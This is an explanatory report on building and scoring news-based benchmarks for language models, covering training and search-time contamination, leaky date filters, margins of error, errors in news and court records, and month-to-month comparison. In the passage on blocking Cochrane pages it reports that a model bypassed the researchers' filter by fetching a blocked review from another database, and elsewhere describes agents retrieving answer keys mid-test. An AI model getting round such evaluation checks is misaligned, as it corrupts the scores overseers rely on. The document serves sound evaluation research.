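| Wrong | Wrong | Found | The models may have seen the answer but failed to recall it |
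| Wrong | Wrong | Not found | The question is probably new |

Only the last row describes a question that suits a test of search, and even then the model has only probably not seen the answer. A report that the check missed may be behind a paywall, and a model that fails with one wording of the question may succeed with another. The check also doesn't prevent leaks during the test, when a model with web access may find the answer key.

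To guard against a wrong cutoff date, a question writer can take the latest date given by either the developer or an independent measurement, then leave a gap of some months. For GPT-6 Astra, the gap would start in June 2026 rather than April. A newly published claim about a walrus in 2022 would still pass this check, so the writer also needs to search for earlier reports.

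## How long does a question stay usable, and can scores from different months be compared?

A question that passes these checks is new only to the models that exist at the time, so question writers have to keep replacing their questions. This makes scores from different months harder to compare, because a model tested in March and one tested in April answer different questions, and one set may be more difficult.

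### Five ways for an answer to reach a model

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it. It describes five routes, and keeping the questions private blocks only the direct one. The examples in the table use the bridge at Kelso Point and the swimming pool at Marlow Ferry, both invented.

| Route | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
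|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, in training | Someone posts the bridge question on a forum | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The question's source, in training | A developer collects the article about the bridge | Trace sources and combine several |
| Temporal | The later outcome, in training | A model trained after the vote gets a question that asks it to predict the vote | Use events later than the training data |
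| Distributional | Many questions of the same pattern, in training | A model has practised on thousands of questions about who employed whom | Change names and details, and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer key, during the test | A search returns a page with the questions and answers | Block such pages and read the search records |

News questions are especially exposed to the derivative route because the source article is public from the start. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 64% from memory on LiveNewsBench questions about May 2025, which it could have done without the test leaking.

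Testing a commercial model also sends private questions to its maker's servers, and the model's search tool may pass parts of them to another company. Outsiders cannot check what those companies keep. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, warn that when millions of queries target one benchmark, even small leaks can shorten its useful life, and that shared search logs can spread its questions further. They did not measure either effect.

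### Finding the answer key during the test

Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds the test itself, or its answers, on the web while taking the test. Finding the reporter's article in an open-web test of news is not contamination, because that is the task.

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues checked whether three search agents from Perplexity were finding copies of the tests online. The agents retrieved a copy from the data-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, and for about 1% on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, or roughly half a point on a whole test. The researchers looked for copies only on Hugging Face, so they may have missed others.

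Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched more widely. They recorded each search step of an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical and scientific questions, and distinguished three levels of leak:

- **Benchmark details:** the search results include the address of a benchmark or exam site. A program compared each address with a list of patterns.
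- **Question context:** the agent opens a page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. A program measured the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question, relative to the question's length.
- **Explicit answer:** the agent opens a page that gives the question and its answer together. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged this. People who reviewed the cases it flagged on MedQA agreed with about 95% of them, and on a sample from Medbullets it found 83% of the real cases.

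The table, calculated from their published counts, gives the share of questions on which each leak happened at least once.

| Benchmark | Questions | Benchmark details | Question context | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
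| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | under 0.1% | 0.9% |

The figures for benchmark details probably overstate the problem. The patterns matched any address containing a word such as "test" or "question", and on two of the six benchmarks the agent was less accurate when such an address appeared. Seeing explicit answers had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right in 8% of cases at the step where it opened the answer and in 90% one step later, although steps without a provisional answer counted as wrong.

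Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can raise scores by up to 4%. This figure apparently comes from HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions whose search results included no benchmark address. But the questions without an address may have been harder. The agent opened the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so explicit answers can have added at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the 507 exposed questions right and about 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks accounted for about 2.5 points of its 87.3% score.

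A high rate of leaks does not always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened a page with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so it had little room to improve. Testers therefore need to run the model without search as well as count the leaks.

A model limited to selected sources can still find the answers if the questions come from those sources. Valyu, an agent that favours curated collections, opened no answers on MedQA. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts that Valyu can search, the leak rate was 65% or 78% (the paper gives both figures).

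### Blocking pages and later dates

The obvious defence is to block pages that contain the answers. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, using questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical research. An agent had to reach a review's conclusion from the underlying studies without reading the review. The filter removed Cochrane pages, pages containing the review's title, and search results dated after the review.

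Blocking lowered every system's F1 score, which here combines the share of the system's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's facts that the system covers. Scores fell by 0.020 to 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best system, o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337.

The filter may have caused part of the fall by removing useful pages. In a check of 150 search outputs, about 7% of what it blocked was harmless, and it missed about 3% of leaks, such as news coverage of a review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also bypassed the filter by recalling a review's identifier and fetching the text from another database, until the researchers fixed this.

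Date filters are less reliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, using Google searches restricted to pages from before a set date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. Later information gets in because publishers update old pages and place links to newer stories beside them. A model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.10 with strongly leaking pages, which would look like much better forecasting. The paper recommends using saved copies of web pages with a fixed date. A fact-checking test that excludes later pages, as VeriTaS does, needs the same precaution.

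### What secrecy costs

Errors in a private test are hard for outsiders to correct. Braintrust found the probable error about Forum for Democracy's seats because it could run the LiveNewsBench questions and read the answer key. If the Columbia team had kept the questions secret, that error might still be lowering the scores of models that answered correctly.

Delayed release keeps most of the benefits of both secrecy and publication. The team holds back a month's questions while it tests the current models, then publishes them with the answer key, the sources and the models' replies. Outsiders can then check the scores, though only after people have used them. Publication spoils the questions for later tests, but news questions are already becoming less useful by then.

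When a question is retired should depend on the model and the test. In a closed-book test of abstention, a question expires for a model once that model's training data may cover the event, so it can remain usable for older models after it expires for newer ones. In an open-web test, the team can ask each new model the old questions without search and retire those it answers. A retired question can still be used to test older knowledge, with the usual risk that the model has seen the question.

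Angulo and colleagues also recommend publishing the procedure that generates the questions, so that others can produce a fresh set. A fresh set helps against the direct, temporal and distributional routes, but not against a model that has read the source or finds the answers during the test. They propose that anyone who publishes a score should state whether they controlled each of the five routes, and they accept "unknown" as an answer.

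Few do so now. Of the 38 documents in their audit, including benchmark papers and developers' reports on models, none covered all five routes and only 5% fully reported controls on direct contamination. These figures are approximate because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed.

### Questions whose answers are not yet settled

A question can also expire because its answer changes, so most question writers avoid facts that are likely to change. LiveBrowseComp uses only facts from the past 90 days and discards questions with unstable answers, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. Discarding them makes the remaining set last longer, but it also excludes developing stories, in which a model often needs to say that nobody knows yet.

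*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a monthly benchmark of news claims, presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. It includes stories that are still developing and fixes the evidence to a date. For November 2025, the team took 737 events from the "World" section of Google News. The model o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about them, split roughly equally among real, fake and ambiguous, and the researchers reviewed every claim. They also collected headlines available three days before each story's date, on that date and three days after it.

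A model judges each claim with each set of headlines, and LiveFact marks its answer in two ways. Classification mode compares the answer with the final verdict, while inference mode compares it with the verdict the evidence supported at the time. Suppose the claim is that Marlow Ferry's council has voted to close its pool, and the story appears on 18 November. In inference mode, the right answer is "ambiguous" with headlines up to 15 November and "real" with headlines up to 18 November.

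Three days before the story, "ambiguous" is correct for 84% of claims, so a program that always gave this answer would have 84% accuracy. None of the 18 models in the main comparison did better, and the closest, Qwen3-32B, scored 82.8%. Macro-F1 is more informative here because the program would get only about 30% on it, while the best model, GPT-5.2, got 64%.

A model can also score well early by answering "ambiguous" too often. Llama-3.1-8B probably did this, since it was right 79% of the time with the early headlines but only 50% with the latest ones. GPT-5.2 sometimes made the same mistake. Of 1,390 fake claims that the headlines could refute on the story's date, it labeled 83% fake and 11% ambiguous, labeled only three claims real, and gave no answer on the other 6%.

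Many of LiveFact's ambiguous claims will never be settled because, by design, o4-mini added details that nobody could verify. One claim was that China had delayed a spacecraft's docking by 45 minutes to suit the evening news. Recognising such a claim is a different skill from recognising that a vote has not yet taken place, and only the early headlines test the second skill. The headlines also come from dated search results, so later information may have leaked into them.

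LiveFact checks for contamination by replacing the names in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump". A model that relies on the evidence should mostly give the same answers. In a trial, Xu and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen3-30B on the claims and their answers, then tested it with the latest headlines.

| Version of Qwen3-30B | Original names | Invented names |
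|---|---|---|
| Before training on the test | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| After training on the test | 99.9% | 84.8% |

The contaminated version lost about 15 points and the clean one lost under 6, so the check detected this leak. The contaminated version still scored 13 points higher with invented names, so the check did not remove its advantage. The drop might be much smaller for a model that had read only the news and never the claims with their answers.

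LiveFact's contamination index multiplies the fall in accuracy by the share of answers that change. The index is 5.18 for the contaminated version and 0.08 for the clean one, but 0.08 must be too low. It is based on only 1.5% of answers changing, yet the clean version's accuracy fell by more than 5 points, which requires more than 5% of answers to change. The difference in accuracy is safer to use than the index.

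### How large a difference can be chance?

Even with clean questions, a score depends partly on which questions the writers happened to choose. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(*p* (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 200 questions and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 5.5 points in either direction. The margin for the difference between two months, with 200 different questions each, grows to 7.8 points because both scores are uncertain. A fall from 80% to 74% could therefore easily be chance. Reducing the margin for the difference to 3 points takes about 1,370 questions a month.

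Comparing two models on the same questions takes far fewer questions than comparing them on different sets, because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, does not affect the difference between their scores. If *d* is the share of questions that only one model gets right, and the scores are close, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 · √(*d* / *n*), where *n* is the number of questions. For two models that each score 80% on 200 questions, with *d* at 10%, the margin is 4.4 percentage points.

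Jung and colleagues gave their systems the same 268 questions. With blocking, o3-deep-research scored 0.337 and o4-mini-deep-research 0.315, a difference of 0.022. Because the questions were shared, the margin of error on that difference was about 0.018, small enough to separate the two systems. If each system had answered a different set of questions, the margin would have been about 0.033, and the difference could have been chance.

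These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but LiveFact has about six claims per event, and a model that is wrong about an event may get several of them wrong. With *m* questions per event and a correlation *r* between their results, a sample of *n* questions is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) *r*) independent ones. If *r* were 0.2, LiveFact's 4,392 claims would be equivalent to only about 2,200 independent claims.

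### Linking one month to the next

Using more questions reduces score differences due to chance, but it cannot show whether November's news was harder than October's. Finding that out requires the two months' tests to have something in common.

One way to compare months is to test the same models in both. Xu and colleagues ran eight of their models again on 4,222 claims from December 2025. With the latest headlines, the accuracy of seven models changed by between −2.7 and +1.7 points, with an average fall of 0.9 points, so December's claims were about as hard as November's. The eighth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise with so many claims, and easier claims should have helped the other models too. A more likely cause is a difference in how the model ran or in how many of its answers the marking program could read.

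For the SciConBench benchmark, Jung and colleagues test three fixed control models each month alongside the latest model from each of seven leading labs. All the models answer a permanent core set of questions and questions from newly published reviews. If the controls do worse on the new questions, those questions are probably harder. This works less well for models that search the web, because the web and the search engine also change. Companies may withdraw commercial models, so at least some controls should be open models that the testers can store.

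Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, turns such overlaps into a common scale. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, it describes each model by its overall performance, *θ*, and each question by its easiness, *β*. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* + *β*))).

Suppose a control model scores 80% in October and 70% in November. If all questions within a month are equally easy, *θ* + *β* is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in October and ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 in November. The control has not changed, so November's questions are harder by 0.54. For a new model that scores 80% in November, *θ* + *β* on October's questions would be 1.39 + 0.54 = 1.93, which corresponds to a score of about 87%. A real analysis would estimate each question's difficulty separately and use several controls.

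Different models do better on different questions, partly because of their training cutoffs, but the simple version assumes that a better model is more likely to be right on every question. For example, a new model may have been trained on October's news but not November's, while an older control was trained on neither. November's questions will then look harder for the new model than they really are.

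Tests from different months can also share some questions, known as anchors. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors to compare the difficulty of translated questions, choosing the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. A news benchmark could similarly use as anchors the questions whose difficulty for its control models changes least from month to month.

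However, anchors have to be old questions, which are the ones most likely to have leaked. If a new model gets 10 of 100 anchors right only because they leaked into its training data, its anchor score rises by 10 points and it appears to have improved. Testers can look for this by checking whether new models gain more on the anchors than on new questions. They can also keep the anchors private and replace a few each month, but then each month-to-month comparison adds error. If each one is off by about 2 points, with independent errors, a comparison across twelve months is off by about 2 × √12, or 7 points.

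### Which facts the test includes

A model's score can change because the mix of subjects in the news changes, even if the model and the difficulty of each kind of question stay the same. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about elections right and 70% of questions about disasters. In a month with 150 election questions and 50 disaster questions, it scores 85%. If the numbers are reversed the next month, it scores 75%. Testers can avoid this by giving each subject the same weight every month and publishing a score for each. Only 39% of the documents that Angulo and colleagues audited fully reported scores for separate groups of questions.

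Weighting cannot help with subjects that the source never covers. LiveFact's "World" section and LiveNewsBench's sources would both miss the vote on Marlow Ferry's pool, so a model could do well on both tests and still be unreliable on local news.

The language of the sources affects which events a test covers, as well as how its questions are worded. LiveFact relies mainly on English-language sources, so it can miss stories and false claims that circulate only in other languages. Translating its claims would test whether models can read those languages, but the events would still be those that English-language outlets chose to cover. Suzgun and colleagues' BBC questions avoid this problem, but the six BBC services covered different stories, so the low Hindi scores may partly reflect harder stories.

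The 95% margin does not account for any of these choices. It describes how much a score would vary if the testers drew more questions from the same sources, so 10,000 questions from the "World" section would give a very precise score for international news but would not show how accurate a model is about a town council.

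## How often is the reporting itself wrong, and what does that do to a score?

Those margins of error are accurate only if the answer key is correct. A key taken from news articles contains some of the reporters' mistakes, and adding more questions does not correct them.

### Asking the people in the story

In 1936, Mitchell Charnley published the first scientific study of newspaper accuracy. He sent articles from three Minnesota newspapers to people quoted in them and asked them to point out mistakes. They found mistakes in 46% of the articles. Most later researchers copied this method, and *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) lists seven more studies with rates between 41% and 61%.

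The largest study, which Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published in 2005, found the highest error rate. He sent out 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers and got 3,287 back. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl compared his results with those from 504 Swiss articles they had checked in much the same way in 2008. The table shows the share of stories in which the people quoted reported each kind of error.

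| Error | American stories | Swiss stories |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Wrong location | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Wrong time | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |

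People may reasonably complain that a story about them was sensationalised, but questions with short answers don't test emphasis. A wrong number, name or date, however, can end up in the answer key. The six kinds of error at the top of the table affected at most 32% of the American stories, and probably fewer, since one story can have several. A misquotation matters only if the question is about what someone said.

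The people quoted can also be mistaken. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, asked reporters at two newspapers in San Jose, California, to respond to 200 alleged errors in their stories. The reporters accepted 46% of the 84 complaints about facts, such as spellings and numbers, but only 5% of the 116 about omissions, misquotations and emphasis. Both sides therefore agreed on about 39 factual errors in 270 stories. Reporters have reasons to deny mistakes, so the true number was probably higher.

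All these rates are per story, while a question usually depends on one or two facts. If 12.9% of stories have a wrong number and each story contains ten numbers, each number has about a 1.4% chance of being wrong, assuming errors are independent. Ten is a guess, and question writers tend to choose a story's main figure, which may be more or less reliable than the rest. Still, a news-based answer key is more likely to have a few percent of its answers wrong than half.

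### Few errors lead to a correction

Newspapers correct very few of the errors that people find. Maier followed up 1,220 stories from ten newspapers in which the people quoted said there were factual errors. The newspapers had corrected only 23, just under 2% (*Let's Talk*, Nieman Reports, 2009). Only about one person in ten had told the newspaper about the error, and 130 complaints led to only four corrections. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories, according to Slate. Maier assumed that the people quoted were right, so some of the uncorrected "errors" may not have been errors.

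The lack of a correction is therefore very weak evidence that a story is accurate. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and newspapers correct 2% of those errors. If the question writer drops every corrected story, 4.9% of the remaining answers are still wrong.

Published corrections tend to come quickly. *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times* (Haslam, Harshman and Prasad, 2024) covers 576 corrections to 486 articles about COVID-19. A quarter of the corrections concerned a number, and 9% concerned a date or time. The median delay was one day and the longest was 91 days. Because the researchers started from published corrections, they could not tell how many errors the newspaper had missed.

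### Machine-written newspaper articles

Newspapers now also publish errors that language models make. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram's detector labelled 5.2% of them as machine-written and another 3.9% as mixed human and machine writing, for a total of 9.1%. The combined share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

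The researchers then checked by hand 100 articles labelled machine-written and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a false statistic, in 41 of the machine-written articles and 5 of the human-written ones. One article said 52% of American women were on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, when the true figure was 19%. Another, about the history of the newspaper that published it, said the paper appeared in print five days a week instead of two. A question writer could easily use either of these false figures.

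Some of the paper's authors work for Pangram, so independent evidence about its detector matters. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had ChatGPT, so false alarms seem rare. But those articles came from three national newspapers, and the detector finds most machine writing in small ones. In a sample of Pangram's labels, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98% of the "human-written" ones but only 78% of the "machine-written" ones.

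The comparison by circulation is less certain than the overall figure. Russell and colleagues had circulation figures, mostly from 2019, for only about half of the articles, and only 24 newspapers had a circulation above 100,000. When they gave each newspaper equal weight, the average shares were 5.0% at the large papers and 8.5% at the small ones. The median small paper's share was 2.9%, so a minority of small papers publish much of the machine-written text.

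The hand check also covered only 100 articles of each type, so the true rates could range from about 32% to 51% for machine-written articles and from 2% to 11% for human-written ones. The two groups may also differ in subject and how much editing they received, so machine writing may not explain the whole gap. The 5% for human-written articles is far below the 48% of stories in which Maier's respondents found a factual error, probably because an outsider can't easily tell when a reporter has misquoted someone.

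Leaving out machine-written articles would help less than you might expect from the 41%, because there are few of them. If both samples are typical, about 7% of articles, excluding the mixed ones, contain an invented claim. Leaving out the machine-written articles would reduce this to 5%.

The technology site CNET eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written stories, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), and this evidence does not depend on a detector. The share is far above the 2% in Maier's study, partly because CNET had put the stories under review. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes how four Norwegian newsrooms differ in their tolerance for such errors. Managers at two newspapers said their organisations needed to become more tolerant of them, while two public-service broadcasters were more cautious.

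The 9.1% figure is for the summer of 2025. The audit's website, AI News Audit (2025), has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of the detector.

### Several outlets, one source

Checking a fact against several outlets helps only if they established it separately, and often they did not. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) traced news stories through French media in 2013 and found that only 33% of online content was original. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, which leaves little time for checking. Russell and colleagues likewise found Associated Press stories in 1,664 groups of identical or very similar articles.

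Errors spread when news outlets copy stories. Porlezza describes a 1977 study that found the same errors in two competing newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. In later German research, about 90% of news agency stories were accurate, but newspapers repeated the errors in the rest.

Suppose each of two outlets has a 5% chance of getting a fact wrong. If they work independently, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If there is an even chance that the second copied the first, both are wrong about 2.6% of the time, roughly ten times as often. Adding a third or fourth copy of the same agency story does not reduce the chance of error.

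A program can find exact copies of a story by comparing the text, but reworded copies are harder to recognise. In the American audit, the detector found machine writing in 3.1% of near-identical copies and 14.3% of looser ones. Some newspapers may therefore be using language models to reword other outlets' stories.

### Claims from unnamed officials

Reporters sometimes rely on anonymous officials, particularly for covert operations such as the dock strike in LiveNewsBench. Readers cannot check the report with such an official, and two outlets may unknowingly have relied on the same one. The answer key should therefore record the claim as an official's statement, not as an established fact.

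Suppose the *Kelso Point Gazette*, an invented newspaper, reports that repairs to the bridge will cost $4 million, according to a port official who asked not to be named. The question "How much will the repairs cost?" treats this estimate as a fact. A safer question is "What repair cost did the *Gazette* report in November 2026, citing an unnamed official?" The answer, $4 million, is still correct if the final bill is $6 million.

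With this wording, the answer key is still correct if the official was wrong, but not if the reporter misheard. The wording also makes the question test whether a model can find a particular report rather than whether it knows the cost. The marker should accept an answer that gives the figure and adds that the port authority has not confirmed it.

### Planted falsehoods

Some false reports are deliberate. Someone may publish an invented story on a site that looks like a local newspaper, or send a false announcement to a real newspaper, and other outlets may copy it. If a question writer's program collects one of these articles, the falsehood can become the answer marked correct.

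Checking that a question is new doesn't filter out invented events, because no earlier reports of them exist and no model can answer from memory except by guessing. In an open-web test, a model then gains a mark for believing such a story and loses one for doubting it and refusing to repeat it.

Restricting the search to known outlets reduces the risk, but the list can include unreliable ones, as LiveNewsBench's does. One newspaper in the American audit turned out to be entirely machine-written, with invented reporters. This shows that a fake outlet can get into a large collection of newspapers, though not that anyone meant to spread false information.

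Deliberate falsehoods made with AI are hard to count. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 articles that Full Fact had published over 15 months about claims that might have involved AI. Full Fact was certain of AI's involvement in only 33 of them. For a question writer, who or what made a false story matters less than whether the answer key rests on a record that the story's maker could not control.

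### What a wrong key does to a score

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, *a* the share of correctly keyed questions that the model gets right, and *m* the share of the key's errors that the model repeats. Its measured score is

*a*(1 − *e*) + *m* · *e*.

If *a* = 95% and *e* = 5%, a model that never repeats the key's errors scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, while one that always repeats them scores 5 points more, or 95.25%.

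The measured scores can put the two models in the wrong order. Suppose the model that never repeats the errors also gives the true answer to 95% of the questions whose answer key is wrong.

| Model | Answers that are true | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Never repeats the key's errors | 95% | 90.25% |
| Always repeats them | 90.25% | 95.25% |

These are extreme cases, but smaller differences in *m* can also change a ranking. If 5% of the key is wrong and one model's *a* is 1 point higher than another's, that lead disappears when the other model repeats 19 percentage points more of the key's errors, because 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.05 × 0.19. If only 1% of the key is wrong, the difference in *m* would have to be 99 points. If two models differ only in *a*, a wrong key can't reverse their order.

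*m* depends on the type of test. In a closed-book test of new facts, it should be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses and errors that the question writer's model and the tested model share. In a supplied-document test, it should be close to 100% for a model that answers faithfully from the document. In an open-web test, it depends largely on which pages the model finds and relies on. A model that relies on the first news report may match a wrong key, while one that finds the official result is marked wrong.

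Testers can look for errors in the answer key by checking questions where several good models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Braintrust found the probable error about Forum for Democracy's seats this way. This method misses errors that the models repeat, which are the ones that raise scores. Testers therefore also need to recheck a random sample of the key. If 6 of 200 answers are wrong, *e* is about 3%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points.

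### Waiting, tracking and a second record

A waiting period gives a story time to settle before the question writer sets the answer. News articles often change after publication. *NewsEdits* (2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles, an average of nearly four each. Many changes add new developments or improve the style, so not all of them indicate errors. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) found that factual updates were most common in politics and sport, so questions on those subjects may need a longer wait.

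In the study by Haslam and colleagues, half of the corrections appeared within about a day, but catching them all would have meant waiting three months. A long wait gives the answer more time to reach new training data, and it does not remove errors that nobody corrects. One compromise is to write the question immediately, save the sources and recheck the answer just before the test.

Tracking corrections means rechecking the sources after a question is in use. Some publishers make this easy, such as Full Fact, whose *Corrections Log* gives the date and nature of each change. It lists a correction on 23 October 2026 to an article that had said "earlier this week" instead of "last week", an error that could have put the wrong date in an answer key.

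Other publishers change articles without a notice. Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues point out in *The Times They Are A-Changin'* that an online publisher can alter an article at any time. Columbia Journalism Review describes an error in an AI-produced article from the newspaper company McClatchy. An editor removed the line containing the error, but McClatchy published no correction. A McClatchy executive said that the article had been factual but had not made clear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. A question writer therefore needs to save a copy of each article and compare it with later versions, as well as watch the corrections page.

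Testers also need to track the source behind each article. Journalists often do not return to a story when a journal retracts the paper behind it, a problem that Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026) discusses. Publishers often mark retractions on their own sites when databases such as PubMed do not, so the journal's site is the best place to check. When a correction changes the answer key, testers should regrade every model's saved answers and publish both the old and new scores.

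A second primary source can reveal errors that nobody has corrected. For the vote on Marlow Ferry's swimming pool, the reporter's count and the council's minutes are separate records, unless the clerk copied the count from the newspaper. If each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, both are wrong 0.04% of the time. When they disagree, the question writer can investigate or drop the question. Russell and colleagues compared an article about a board of commissioners' meeting with the transcript. Most of the article's quotations did not match the transcript word for word, though most were paraphrases of what people had said or close to it.

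Researchers proposed checking news against official records more than 40 years ago, but Porlezza notes that many facts in a news story have no such record. Requiring two primary sources would exclude many of these facts, including most of what people tell reporters in interviews. A question writer can still use an interview by asking what the person said, according to the newspaper.

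## Can court records serve as an answer key?

A question writer can check a news story against official records, including court records. Court records are good evidence of what happened in court, such as who sued whom, what a judge ordered and when. They are weaker evidence of the events in dispute, because a court sees only the evidence the parties present and can decide wrongly.

### What each document establishes

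A docket is a court's running list of the documents in a case. Each entry shows that somebody filed a document or that the court issued one. A complaint, which starts a civil case, shows what the plaintiff alleges. A verdict or a judge's finding shows what the jury or judge concluded from the evidence. None of these proves beyond doubt what happened. A not-guilty verdict, for example, means only that prosecutors did not prove the charge.

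*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* shows why question writers need to keep these documents apart. The case is about House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that a group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025. Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with an injunction. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over the case.

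The reason was a series of errors that began with the restraining order Wingate issued on 20 July 2025. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and cited statements by four people who do not appear in the case record. Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft and that this draft was docketed by mistake. After the state pointed out the errors, the court replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version that kept the original date.

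| Document | Sound question | Unsound question | Why it is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docket entry | When did the state file its motion to clarify the restraining order? (22 July 2025) | When did the court issue the corrected restraining order? | The version on the docket carries the date 20 July, before the state had pointed out the errors |
| Complaint | Which Mississippi law did the plaintiffs challenge in June 2025? (House Bill 1193) | Is House Bill 1193 unconstitutional? | This is the plaintiffs' argument, and the appeals court did not decide it |
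| Trial judge's order | Which judge issued the July 2025 restraining order? (Henry Wingate) | How many colleges had cancelled DEI programmes because of the law? | The figure in the order, three, had no evidence behind it |
| Appeals court's opinion | What did the Fifth Circuit do with the preliminary injunction? (It vacated it) | Which AI tool caused the errors? | The court relied on Wingate's own explanation |

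The case has not gone to trial, so there is no verdict to ask about. The sound questions are all about something a party or a court did by filing or issuing the document. The complaint is the best source for the plaintiffs' names because filing it made them plaintiffs. Taking the names from the July order would have put 11 wrong answers in the key, and a model that repeated them would have been marked correct, as happens with errors in news stories.

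### Dates, fixed wording and obscure cases

Court documents are easier to date and attribute than most web pages. Every page of the judgment in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026) is stamped with the case number, document number, page number and filing date, 11 August 2026. The judgment names the judges and gives the result in standard terms, "affirmed in part and reversed in part". A marker can check an answer against those words and reject one that says only "reversed". *Gavel* (2026), a benchmark for summarising long case files, has a checklist of such facts, including the judge's name, the main motions and rulings, and the outcome of any appeal.

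Most lawsuits also get no press coverage, so they can supply the obscure facts that news benchmarks lack. A model could still guess how a judge ruled on a motion, because the judge can usually only grant it, deny it or grant part of it. A question about a ruling should therefore ask for something less predictable, such as the date of a hearing.

Old rulings can't test how models handle unseen facts, because the rulings may be in their training data. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave models only the citation of an American case and five possible holdings (legal conclusions). Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right one 74% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

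A new ruling can contain old facts too. Even the corrected restraining order in the Mississippi case cited a ruling that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation in July 2025. A test question about the citation is therefore not new, even if the writer takes it from the Fifth Circuit's opinion, issued 15 months later.

### Rulings that do not last

An appeal can change an answer years after a trial. A Louisiana trial ended in a $125 million judgment against the Port of Lake Charles. A district court later threw out the judgment because the magistrate judge who ran the trial had not fully disclosed a 40-year friendship with a lawyer for the winning company. The Fifth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2026, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Ax Of $125M Judgment Over Judge Friendship*. $125 million is no longer the correct answer to "How much must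 the port pay?", though it is still correct for "How much did the magistrate judge order the port to pay?" The next month, the same appeals court ordered a new trial in another case because of the defence lawyers' conduct (Law360's *'Petulant' Attorney Behavior Requires New Trial, 5th Circ. Says*).

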